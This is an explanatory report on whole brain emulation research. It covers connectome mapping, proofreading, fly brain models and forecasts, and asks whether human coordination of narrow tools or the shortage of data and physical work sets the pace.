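# Human coordination of narrow AI tools in brain emulation research

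## Brain emulation and the tools it depends on

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software, producing a computer model that reproduces the brain's workings closely enough to behave as it does. Researchers hope to use such models to test treatments for brain disease, and to study memory and thought in a system where they can change any part and rerun the experiment. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew up a technical roadmap for it in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between emulation and simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate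 the diarist's style but would probably make up a plausible answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary.

No one has yet emulated any animal faithfully, not even the worm *C. elegans*, even though it has only about 300 neurons and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Brain emulation requires many specialised instruments and programs, built by different groups, and the output of each becomes the input of the next.

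### From a block of tissue to a running model

MICrONS, a consortium that the US intelligence research agency IARPA set up in 2016, has put a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex through most of the stages. While the mouse was alive, the team filmed calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires, in about 75,000 neurons for roughly two hours. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives the frame rate as 6 to 10 frames a second, which is too slow to catch single spikes. Researchers later use such recordings to check any model of the same tissue.

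Chemicals stabilise the block of tissue, and heavy metals stain its membranes. A diamond knife then cuts the block into sections, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one. One millimetre of tissue yields between 10,000 and 33,000 sections. The MICrONS images fill more than a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Sections tear or go missing, and neighbouring images fail to line up. Alignment software has reduced misalignment to as little as 0.06% of image pairs in some datasets, but Zanichelli and colleagues still count it among the main causes of errors in the next stage. Electron microscopy also shows shapes but very few molecules, which matters at later stages.

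Segmentation is the automatic tracing of each neuron through the stack of aligned images. It assigns every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) to one cell. Neural networks do the tracing. One common type, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and expands outward to the membrane. Separate software marks the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, and found 523 million of them in the MICrONS block. Tracing errors either split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. Long fibres are the most likely to contain errors. If the tracer fails independently with probability p at each section, it traces a fibre that crosses N sections without error with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.001%, a rate that Schons uses as an illustration, and sections are 30 nanometres thick, a fibre one millimetre long is traced whole about 72% of the time, and a fibre one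 centimetre long about 4% of the time.

Proofreaders correct the segmentation to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them. They work by hand in editing software, and the hardest mouse neurons can take 40 hours each. By January 2025 they had cleaned about 1,700 axons in a block of about 120,000 neurons, so anyone who builds a model from it gets mostly unchecked data. The effect of the remaining errors varies. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) compared an early and a later release of one fly's compass circuit, a few hundred neurons that keep track of the fly's heading. Proofreading had changed the circuit by 15% to 96% of the difference between the two most similar flies, depending on the measure. The circuit did not change in another fly, where proofreaders had finished it before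 the earlier release.

A map of connections does not show how each neuron behaves. Physiology inference estimates this behavior from the neuron's shape, wiring or molecules, without recording its activity. It uses the connectome and the images it was built from to estimate parameters such as whether a synapse excites or inhibits and how strongly. One tool is an image classifier that predicts which transmitter a neuron releases; a wrong prediction can make an inhibitory synapse excitatory in the model. Another approach sets unknown parameters through training. *FlyHack* (2026) describes flyvis, a model of fly vision in which the wiring of 64 cell types comes from the connectome. Its makers set the remaining 734 parameters by training the network to estimate visual motion. The trained network predicted the responses of many of the cell types to images without being fitted to neural recordings.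 The approach is still speculative for mammals.

Models of mouse cortex rely partly on assumed connections, so the last two stages are easier to follow in the fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) modeled 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly. They used spiking-network software to turn the connectome and the predicted transmitters into a network that runs. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, leaks charge over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. The team took these neuron settings from an earlier fly model and did no tuning. This stage introduces error through simplification, because every neuron follows the same equation whatever its type.

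Minnick and colleagues tested the network by driving 15 pathways with known roles, and repeated each test on a copy with shuffled wiring. They wrote down the pass criteria beforehand, and seven pathways passed. They also ran the network inside a simulated body, where it steered to 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas, compared with 18% for a rewired network. This stage produces a list of matches and mismatches, but a match can be misleading. One steering neuron passed because it raised the drive to the legs on its own side, as the criterion required. In the simulated body, that extra drive turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

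### The four jobs of integration

Integration means joining these tools into one program. It consists of matching formats, setting error tolerances between stages, resolving conflicting results and choosing the next experiment.

Data formats differ even between datasets on the same subject. Yad and Nabila compared the compass circuit in four flies, whose connectomes came from three groups that used different imaging, segmentation and synapse detection. They first rebuilt all four circuits under common rules, such as counting two neurons as connected only if they had at least three synapses between them. To match neurons between flies, they then worked out each neuron's position on the compass from its wiring and paired neurons by rank. In the two flies with anatomical labels to check against, the pairing was right for every neuron of three types and for 83% of a fourth.

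A tolerance is the amount of error that one stage can leave without spoiling the next. Yad and Nabila trained networks on each fly's wiring to remember a heading, and the networks were accurate to within about a degree. Changing all the connection strengths by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Swapping one synapse detector for another on the same fly changed the measured wiring by about four fifths of the distance between the two most similar flies. A detector that looks adequate by itself can therefore be far too inaccurate for the model built on it. Part of the fragility came from the training. Networks trained with heavy noise were much less precise, with an error of about 21 degrees, but a 5% cut in connection strengths hardly made them worse. The accuracy needed in synapse detection therefore depends on how the modeller trains the network several stages later, so someone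 who understands both stages has to set the tolerance.

A single dataset can contain conflicting information about a neuron. In the fly, a neuron called APL inhibits the Kenyon cells, which encode smells. The connectome's annotations list its transmitter as GABA, which is inhibitory, and mark this as verified, but the image classifier predicted acetylcholine, which is excitatory. Minnick and colleagues used the classifier to decide whether each neuron was excitatory or inhibitory, so APL excites the Kenyon cells in their model. An odour activated 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly. Silencing the cell labelled APL reduced this only to 61%. By gradually reducing the output of a different class of excitatory neurons, the team found that these were the larger cause. In such cases, researchers have to decide whether experimental evidence overrides a prediction,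 and whether one known error justifies an exception to a uniform rule.

The same model also shows how a failed test can point to the next experiment. A fly's escape jump starts with a neuron called the giant fibre, which excites a motor neuron for the jump. In the model, the signal stopped between the two because the connectome records only 13 chemical synapses there, half a percent of the motor neuron's input. In the animal, the signal passes mainly through electrical synapses, which the connectome does not record. When the researchers added a connection by hand to replace the electrical one, the signal passed, so the obvious next measurement is electrical coupling. Modellers need a link to a laboratory to act on such a finding, and some do not have one. OpenWorm, an open project that has simulated *C. elegans* since the 2010s, relied on other scientists' data and had no say in what they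 collected next, according to Schons's interview with its former leader, Stephen Larson.

### Narrow tools and general agents

A flood-filling network is a narrow tool because it does one kind of task and does nothing until someone gives it images. Microscopes and transmitter classifiers are narrow in the same way. A general agent is an AI system that can pursue many kinds of goals over many steps, choosing its own actions and tools. An automated microscope that refocuses and rescans all night is not a general agent because it has a single purpose, and a chatbot that answers one question on any subject is not one because it stops after the answer.

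Today's coding agents are language models with access to files and a command line. The user describes a result, and the agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. The same agent can convert a connectome from one format to another and then fit a neuron model to recordings without retraining. Coding agents therefore count as general agents, even if their skill is uneven.

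A coding agent's limits often come from its assignment. A person gives it a bounded task, with a limited goal, limited resources and a definite end. The person remains the orchestrator, deciding which tool runs, on what data and in what order. In the engineer Eric Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services", many task-focused systems together supply general capability in this way. His critics expect people to hand the orchestrator's role to an agent as well.

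### How far away emulation is

Any claim that better coordination would save decades depends on when human brain emulation would otherwise arrive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons (2026), who led the 2025 review, puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, provided that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He allows for a further 20 to 50 years, which would move the date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The Allen Institute (2026), a research organisation in Seattle whose investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the review, also says "a few decades", and expects fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years.

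In the LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), djbinder interprets the expert estimates as "mid-2040s at the earliest", assuming that nobody builds artificial general intelligence first. This is slightly earlier than Schons's own wording. djbinder adds that such forecasts generally concern running a brain for a few seconds. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic brains assembled from many individuals' data, without any one person's memories. A neuroscientist quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* is more pessimistic about copying a specific mind, and would be "shocked" to see it work within 100 years.

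These figures replace estimates from the early 2010s that were based on much less data. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) considered whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They named four necessary technologies: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings for it. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran many random scenarios for funding, scanning, computing and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. The newer optimistic date is about 15 years earlier than 2064, and the newer pessimistic one is decades later.

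The late 2040s are little more than twenty years from the end of 2026. Bringing that date forward by two decades would mean a human emulation before 2030, and no one yet has even a mouse connectome. "Saving decades" therefore makes sense as a goal only if the slower forecasts are right, for instance by bringing an emulation due in 2080 forward to 2050. Coordination would then have to account for much of the difference between the slow and fast forecasts. That is open to doubt, because the review's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names experimental data as the main barrier.

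Few people can do the coordinating. Zanichelli and colleagues tentatively estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. Laboratories tend to excel at one method, while integration requires people who understand several. The first question is whether so small a group can combine the tools' results fast enough to bring emulation forward by decades. The second is what happens if it cannot, and in particular whether research programs will give the work of integration to general agents to remove human delay.

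## The view that scientists can coordinate the tools themselves

On this view, scientists keep combining the tools themselves, as they do today. Existing plans for human-run programs support the claim that narrow tools can take many years off the work while people still coordinate them. The researchers who made these plans do not make the stronger claim that better coordination alone would save decades.

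Scientists who hold this view are hopeful because estimates for mapping the mouse brain have fallen. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected a whole mouse connectome to take up to 17 years and human proofreading alone to cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now sees a path to one in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. He credits three advances, none of which is a general agent: a polymer that swells tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and tracing software that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. The shorter timeline is still a forecast, and it is for a map rather than an emulation.

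Schons would spend about $100 million to turn scattered laboratory work into an industrial pipeline for animals with fewer than a million neurons. The at-a-glance summary of the review *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) also lists cheaper steps. About $100,000 would pay for a checklist of what neuroscience papers must report, or for common benchmarks for brain models. About $1 million would fund an organisation to coordinate roadmaps and conferences, and about $10 million would buy datasets that combine wiring, activity and behaviour. People do the coordinating in all these proposals. The summary describes present funding as "fragmented across many small academic grants" and proposes money and institutions as the remedy for poor coordination.

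### Shared formats

Modularity makes the work of combining results manageable. In a modular program, each group agrees on the format of the results it will pass on, and can then change its own methods without consulting everyone else.

Suppose a program has eight tools that each store data differently, and any two of them may need to exchange results. With a separate two-way converter for every pair, n tools need n(n − 1)/2 converters, which is 28 for eight tools. With a shared format, each tool needs only one converter, to and from that format, so eight are enough. Adding a ninth tool would require eight more converters under the pairwise approach but only one more with the shared format.

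The figure of 28 converters is an upper limit. In a strict chain, where each tool feeds only the next, eight tools need seven converters, and a shared format saves nothing. Most research falls between these cases because several groups build rival tools for the same stage. If the eight tools are two alternatives at each of four stages, combining them freely requires four converters between each stage and the next, or 12 in all.

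*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) names two initiatives that promote such standards. Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) is a file format that stores recordings of neural activity together with a description of the equipment, the stimulus and the animal's behaviour. The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS) sets rules for naming and arranging the files of a brain-imaging study, so that one analysis program can find the files it needs in any laboratory's data.

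Connectomes need something more because they change while people are using them. Each time a proofreader splits or merges neurons, the edit assigns some synapses to a different neuron. Fly researchers handle this with the Connectome Annotation Versioning Engine (CAVE), which stores the segmentation together with the notes people attach to it. For example, a proofreader's note that a cell is complete is attached to a point in space, and after later edits it applies to whichever cell contains that point.

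The fly project also releases numbered snapshots. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, snapshot 630 contained 127,978 neurons, with the visual lobes about 80% complete, and snapshot 783 contained 139,255, with the lobes complete. A modeller can build on one snapshot while proofreading continues, and others can repeat the work exactly.

### How FlyWire divided the work

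That fly project is FlyWire, an online collaboration that began in 2019 and produced the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, count 54.5 million synapses between 139,255 neurons. FlyWire used microscope images that one laboratory had released in 2018, along with a synapse detector and a classifier that predicts neurotransmitters, both from other groups. The FlyWire team realigned the images and segmented them again. The synapse detector had run on the old alignment, so the team had to move every synapse into the new coordinates before attaching it to a neuron.

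Proofreading was the largest human task. At first, fly laboratories corrected the neurons they were already studying. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge, which included staff at two companies, then did most of the rest with help from volunteers. FlyWire recruited the volunteers from the top 100 players of Eyewire, an online game in which the public traces neurons. Newcomers practised on a full copy of the data, and a coordinator tested them before they could edit the real version. Some volunteers wrote add-on software and a visual guide to cell types that others used.

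The professional proofreaders followed a fixed order, so nobody had to decide case by case which fragments deserved attention. They began with every segment in the central brain that contained a cell nucleus. They then took the remaining pieces from the most synapses to the fewest, down to a threshold of 100, and finished with smaller pieces that had at least one connection of 15 synapses or more.

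Version 783 took 3,013,513 edits. From timed samples, Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that an edit took 79 seconds on average, for a total of 33.1 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. They call the figure rough. Over about five years, that equals fewer than seven people working full time, although hundreds of people from more than 50 laboratories took part. An earlier map of only part of a fly brain took 50 person-years.

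FlyWire also opened its data to fly researchers long before the map was finished. Several groups published studies of completed regions while other regions were still being proofread.

### The brain model built on the map

One group used snapshot 630 to build a running model of the brain, and published it on the same day as the connectome itself. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons with standard spiking-network software. Every neuron has the same settings. Its voltage v follows

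dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,

where the resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells. The change is positive if the upstream neuron excites and negative if it inhibits. The receiving neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts.

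The 0.275 is the only value the team fitted. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other values came from earlier experiments and models, and the wiring came from FlyWire. The same sugar signal activated MN9 in every simulation with the true wiring, but in only one of 100 simulations when the team shuffled the connection strengths as a control.

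The team then tested predictions in living flies. They used light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted a response for 11 types, and ten of them produced one. It had predicted no response for the other 95, but four of those produced one. More surprisingly, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons that earlier work had linked to attraction to low salt would suppress feeding. In the flies they did, except when the sugar was very strong.

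Of the 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% agreed with experiment. That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because most neurons in the light experiment do not move the proboscis, and guessing "no response" for all 106 types would have been right about 87% of the time. Without that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly where neurons inhibit others that are constantly active, since every model neuron is silent until something drives it. They also expect poor results for circuits that depend on hormones or other slow chemical signals.

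This is a strong case for modularity in terms of human effort, because FlyWire's builders did not have to plan the model and the modellers did not have to map a brain. But 23 of the modelling paper's 27 authors also appear in the FlyWire paper's author list, which includes consortium members. They knew the map's weaknesses first-hand, so their success does not show that outsiders could have built the model from the files alone.

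### Giving the model a body

Eon Systems, a small San Francisco startup, later joined the brain model to a simulated body. Philip Shiu, the model's first author, became the company's head of engineering. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), five people combined three published components: the Shiu model, a separate model of fly vision, and NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints.

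The simulation runs in a loop. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads the motor neuron for feeding and a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body. It turns their activity into commands such as "turn", "go forward" or "groom", which ready-made controllers carry out. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes the sensory input for the next loop. In Eon's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats.

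Eon's chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". The LessWrong essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains why neuroscientists objected. The brain model does not coordinate the six legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. The controllers could already produce walking and grooming, so a short script with rules such as "if there is dust, groom" could have produced much the same video. Eon concedes most of this in its own account, which describes the visual activity in the video as "somewhat decorative" and says the team set the links between neurons and movements by hand.

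Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues illustrated the objection in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to a fly's body and trained the combination by trial and reward until it walked. A worm's nervous system doesn't control legs, so lifelike walking is weak evidence that a model has the right brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu as agreeing that Eon's fly is not a "full blown copy". In the same article, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, suggests that a random network might have worked as well. The article also reports that Eon trained its system by trial and reward, but Eon describes controllers trained to imitate real flies.

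The critics want models with more neurons and better tests. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, argues that testing outward behaviour is not enough and that researchers must compare circuit activity in the model with recordings from real flies. The 2026 model by Minnick and colleagues meets some of the objections because it includes the nerve cord and the team compared it with rewired copies.

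In September 2026 Janelia, Google and partners released a more complete map, covering more than 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). Outside programmers soon used it to play video games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had learned a single music track and made little use of what the fly saw. In others, the programmers had trained such flexible software around the connectome that the wiring hardly mattered.

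These projects suggest that joining published parts is no longer slow. Brunton's team started in December 2025 and posted its results the following spring, and the hobbyists needed only days. Eon's harder problem was working out how much a given firing rate should turn the body or speed it up. The company suggests that more recordings from living flies could help. A general agent assembling the same parts would also have lacked these measurements.

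### Judgement about quality

Critics of the human-run approach can point out that a shared format does not ensure that the data are correct. FlyWire's image files, for example, were readable even though the original microscopy had flipped left and right. Three members of the consortium noticed the problem because certain cells connected to a lopsided structure on the wrong side. The team corrected the labels but could not flip the images. Shiu and colleagues had to warn readers that their "right" taste neurons were the "left" ones of earlier papers.

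Other choices require knowledge of the biology. The transmitter glutamate can excite or inhibit a fly neuron, so the label "glutamate" is not enough to determine its effect. Shiu and colleagues assumed from earlier experiments that it inhibits. When they used the same file but assumed the opposite, the share of false alarms in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

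Defenders can reply that some of this judgement is built into good tools. A trusted module is a tool or dataset whose makers have tested it, published its accuracy and said where it fails, so that other groups can use it without repeating the checks. FlyWire has many of these features. Anyone can see who named a neuron and ask that person about it. When a user marks a cell as complete, the system records its shape and flags the cell for review if later edits change it substantially. To measure quality, expert proofreaders rechecked 826 random neurons without knowing which ones were part of the test. The original versions scored 99.2% for agreement in volume with the rechecked ones, on a measure that counts both missing and wrongly added pieces.

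The Shiu model has a published record of the same kind. The team raised and lowered the model's one fitted parameter by 30%, and accuracy stayed between 85% and 88%, so later users know that the results do not depend on its exact value. Experts check this once and every later group benefits, just as one converter to a shared format serves every other tool. This would matter a great deal in a field with a few hundred specialists.

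A quality score is harder to reuse than a file format, though, because it covers only what its makers chose to measure. FlyWire's 99.2% refers to the volume of neurons. Proofreaders concentrated on the main branches and mostly left the fine twigs, where neurons receive most of their input, so FlyWire has attached 93.7% of the sending sides of synapses to proofread neurons but only 44.7% of the receiving sides. Raising the second figure to 50% would mean proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments. This gap matters to researchers who need every weak connection, though not to those who study the shapes of neurons.

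The transmitter classifier raises a similar problem. Its makers report that it is right for 94% of neurons. If that rate held across the Shiu model, about 7,600 neurons would be mislabeled, which may not matter in one circuit but could seriously distort the results in another. Cutting the number of converters from 28 to eight therefore does not guarantee the same cut in the number of checks, because each new combination of tools can depend on a property that nobody has measured. For example, the tests of the Shiu model covered taste, feeding and grooming, but much of Eon's video shows a fly walking.

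## The view that data and physical work set the pace

Eon's team could join published parts quickly, but it lacked the recordings it needed to set the links between brain and body. On the view that data and physical work set the pace, most of brain emulation has the same problem, because the results people would join don't yet exist for most brains. If so, human integration causes little of the delay, and handing it to a general agent would save little time.

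The main support for this view comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who conclude that the field mostly lacks good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Schons illustrates the point about hardware with the worm *C. elegans*. A computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has, but researchers haven't emulated the worm because they lack the measurements to set those neurons' parameters correctly.

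### Wiring has outrun activity

The data shortage is worst for recordings of living brains. The cost of mapping a neuron's wiring has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recording has improved too, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no method that captures single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best worm recordings cover about half the neurons while the animal is held still, and less than a third while it crawls, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and tracking software loses the cells.

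Schons calculates that sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The best optical systems manage about 20 million, from a million neurons read 20 times a second, which is too few by a factor of 700 for the mouse and 860,000 for the human. Schons puts past growth at about a thousandfold in 40 years, and at that rate it would take nearly 40 more years to reach the mouse figure and nearly 80 to reach the human one. But his starting figure for the 1980s, five neurons read 200 times a second, implies 20,000-fold growth, which would shorten the waits to about 26 and 55 years. Both extrapolations are optimistic, because light does not reach neurons deep in a large brain.

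Even a full recording of neural activity might not be enough to determine a model's settings, because different settings can produce the same activity. Modellers therefore also need experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure what changes. For mammals, the remaining option is physiology inference, which Schons calls "surprisingly underexplored".

The most useful data come from recording an animal's brain activity and then mapping the wiring of the same brain. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google have spent five years doing this for one larval zebrafish. They needed hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons during behaviour and then scan the same fish with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Better file formats would not have produced that dataset sooner, but the three institutions did have to agree on one animal and one plan.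 A lack of coordination may therefore explain some of the shortage of data, since a lab that only records activity and a lab that only maps wiring must work together to get both kinds of data from the same brain.

### Proofreading, the bottleneck that is shrinking

The slowest part of the zebrafish project was proofreading the neurons. The Wellcome Trust estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for imaging it. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years, which is nearly three hours per neuron for 70 million neurons and a 2,000-hour working year.

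E11 Bio (2024), the research organisation that developed the protein labels that colour each neuron, says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost of such a project. But its own breakdown, which adds $800 million for alignment and segmentation, puts the share at 86% to 95%. A human brain would need far more proofreading. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. djbinder's essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* extends that rate to the whole brain and gets about 300 billion hours.

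Proofreaders decide whether two fragments belong together. This doesn't require integration, such as choosing the next experiment or reconciling two laboratories' methods. So if proofreading is the main human delay, better narrow tools can remove it while people continue to coordinate the research.

PATHFINDER, Google's tracing system, has already removed much of the proofreading work. It proposes ways to join fragments and rejects joins that would give a neuron an implausible shape. At the rate Schons reports for a proofreader using PATHFINDER, 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,700 person-years. In 2026 Google Research cut the remaining errors by 4.4% by adding artificial neuron shapes to the training data, and estimated that this would save 157 person-years for a mouse brain. That implies a total of nearly 3,600 person-years,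 but both figures come from the same group, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The drop from 100,000 person-years to about 3,700 is 27-fold, so the 80-fold saving usually quoted for PATHFINDER must start from a slower rate than Wellcome's. The remaining 3,700 person-years are still more than a hundred times the work that went into FlyWire, and would cost between $260 million and $780 million at the $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year that Wellcome's figures imply. Reaching Schons's lower estimate of $100 million for an entire mouse connectome therefore requires further automation, perhaps from E11 Bio's labels.

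### What the newest tools still leave to people

Software is now good at finding pieces of neurons that belong together. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues at Janelia (2025) trained a network on 40,000 past decisions by people proofreading fly brain reconstructions and tested it on 20,000 others. The proofreaders had accepted about 20 of every 100 proposed joins. The network can also pick out about 20, of which 18 are right. A person who checks only those 20 can reject the two mistakes and make 90% of the correct joins with a fifth of the effort and no loss of accuracy.

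Huang and colleagues then let the network attach small loose fragments without a human check. It examined about a million and attached 200,000, with an expected error rate below 3%. Doing this by hand would have taken about four person-years, compared with 50 to 100 for a large fly connectome. The team could not have examined all those fragments by hand, so the gain was mostly a more complete map. The share of synapses with both partners identified rose by 1.3 percentage points. For another kind of split error, the software in *Probe-EM* (2026) cut manual proofreading time by 33.4% while a person stayed in control.

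Separating neurons that the software has wrongly merged is harder. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) describes one model trained on more than 700,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. The model matched human accuracy at correcting splits and at spotting merges. But correcting a merge requires finding the boundary between two cells through a three-dimensional object, which is more than the yes-or-no judgement needed to spot one.

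*ContactCut* (Ko, Jeong and Wang, 2026) addresses the second step. The program starts from a point near the error, tries cutting at each nearby contact between small blocks of tissue, and ranks the resulting divisions of the whole object. On past corrections from the MICrONS mouse data, its chosen cuts had an average overlap of 0.66 with the experts' version, where 1 is perfect and leaving the merge alone scores 0.36. In the cases that every tested method could process, it put at least 90% of the volume on the right side only 42% of the time. The best available single cut scored 0.84 on average, so the program often had a good cut among its candidates but chose a worse one. A list of six candidates usually included one almost as good as the best, which suggests that a person could choose from a short list instead of drawing the boundary.

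General models do not yet replace these specialised tools. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, microscope images from mouse and fly and asked them to spot split and merge errors. With no examples to learn from, the models were right 57% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best small networks trained for the job scored 80% to 95%. Newer general models may do better. The researchers also trained open general models on a few thousand labelled images, in effect turning them into narrow tools. These models roughly matched the specialists, and the best of them was better at spotting merges in species it had not been trained on.

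Huang and colleagues think segmentation is unlikely to become good enough soon to eliminate manual work. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, published in September 2026, even a fly brain takes years of human effort to verify and annotate. Schons calculates that the whole process would have to cost one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost about $1 billion. Proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

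### What one human scan would take

Even if proofreading were free, someone would still have to prepare and photograph the tissue. djbinder has estimated what that would involve for one human brain.

The human brain's volume is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The best method that swells tissue and labels it densely images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, so one microscope running continuously covers about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. Imaging the whole brain in a year would take about 900,000 of these microscopes. Another kind of microscope collects images 56 times as fast, but too coarsely to trace every neuron. djbinder assumes that engineers can reach this speed at the finer resolution of the first method. The work would then take 16,000 microscopes running for a year, with parts costing $1 billion to $2 billion in total. If the combined method is slower than assumed,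 the number of microscopes rises in proportion.

The laboratory would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks. Each block needs 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling, depending on how many rounds of staining it gets, for a total of 900 to 1,500 person-years. djbinder rounds this to between 1,000 and 2,000 full-time staff. More microscopes and workers would shorten the scan but not the chemistry, because gels have to set and stains have to soak in. djbinder allows several weeks for this regardless of budget.

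Trials on mice have to come first. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later finds it failed to stain an important molecule cannot stain and scan the same brain again. djbinder would scan at least one whole mouse brain, build the emulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's. He thinks two months per round of testing would be optimistic.

These calculations are rough. djbinder used Anthropic's model Claude extensively for the estimates and the writing, and says the appendices, which detail staffing and equipment, are mostly Claude's work. At least one appendix figure is wrong. It gives the width of a one-millimetre block after 16-fold expansion as 16 centimetres instead of 16 millimetres, so the estimate of the space needed for the gels is about a thousand times too high. The microscope and staffing totals follow from their stated inputs, but those inputs are uncertain.

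### Decades without general AI, about a year with it

The same essay contains the best evidence against the idea that physical work explains the long wait for human emulation. djbinder expects emulation to take decades if nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), but thinks it might take about a year if AGI arrived tomorrow and around $10 billion were available for equipment. The estimate assumes superintelligent AI, although the year is counted from the arrival of AGI. Superintelligent AI would make segmentation and proofreading nearly free and greatly improve the design of experiments, but three steps would remain.

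| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Lab-grown neurons take 1–3 months to mature, and the work needs two to four batches |
| Trials on mice | 2–4 months | Each repeat of the scan, model and behaviour check takes weeks to months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue preparation and imaging |

Done one after another, these steps take 7 to 20 months in total. djbinder's text gives about six months as the very optimistic case and more than 12 as realistic, while the essay's summary gives "several years". On the step-by-step figures, even the slowest case is only 8% of a 20-year wait, so chemistry and biology do not account for most of the decades. The rest must come from things that the AGI scenario changes, and it changes several at once.

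Money is the most obvious constraint. djbinder puts current spending on brain emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so $10 billion equals several centuries of spending at that rate. No improvement in coordination would let the field buy the equipment on its current budget. But djbinder also thinks a sudden billion dollars would not bring proportional progress, because a field of a few hundred people would need years to hire, train and build laboratories.

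Getting enough equipment depends on both money and manufacturing. A three-month scan needs about 64,000 microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan. World production of comparable research microscopes is a few hundred a year, according to the essay's appendix. The AGI timeline therefore requires factories to expand production more than a hundredfold during the neuron experiments. djbinder considers this a modest industrial task, limited by the supply of parts. If it took five years, physical work would account for much more than 8% of the wait.

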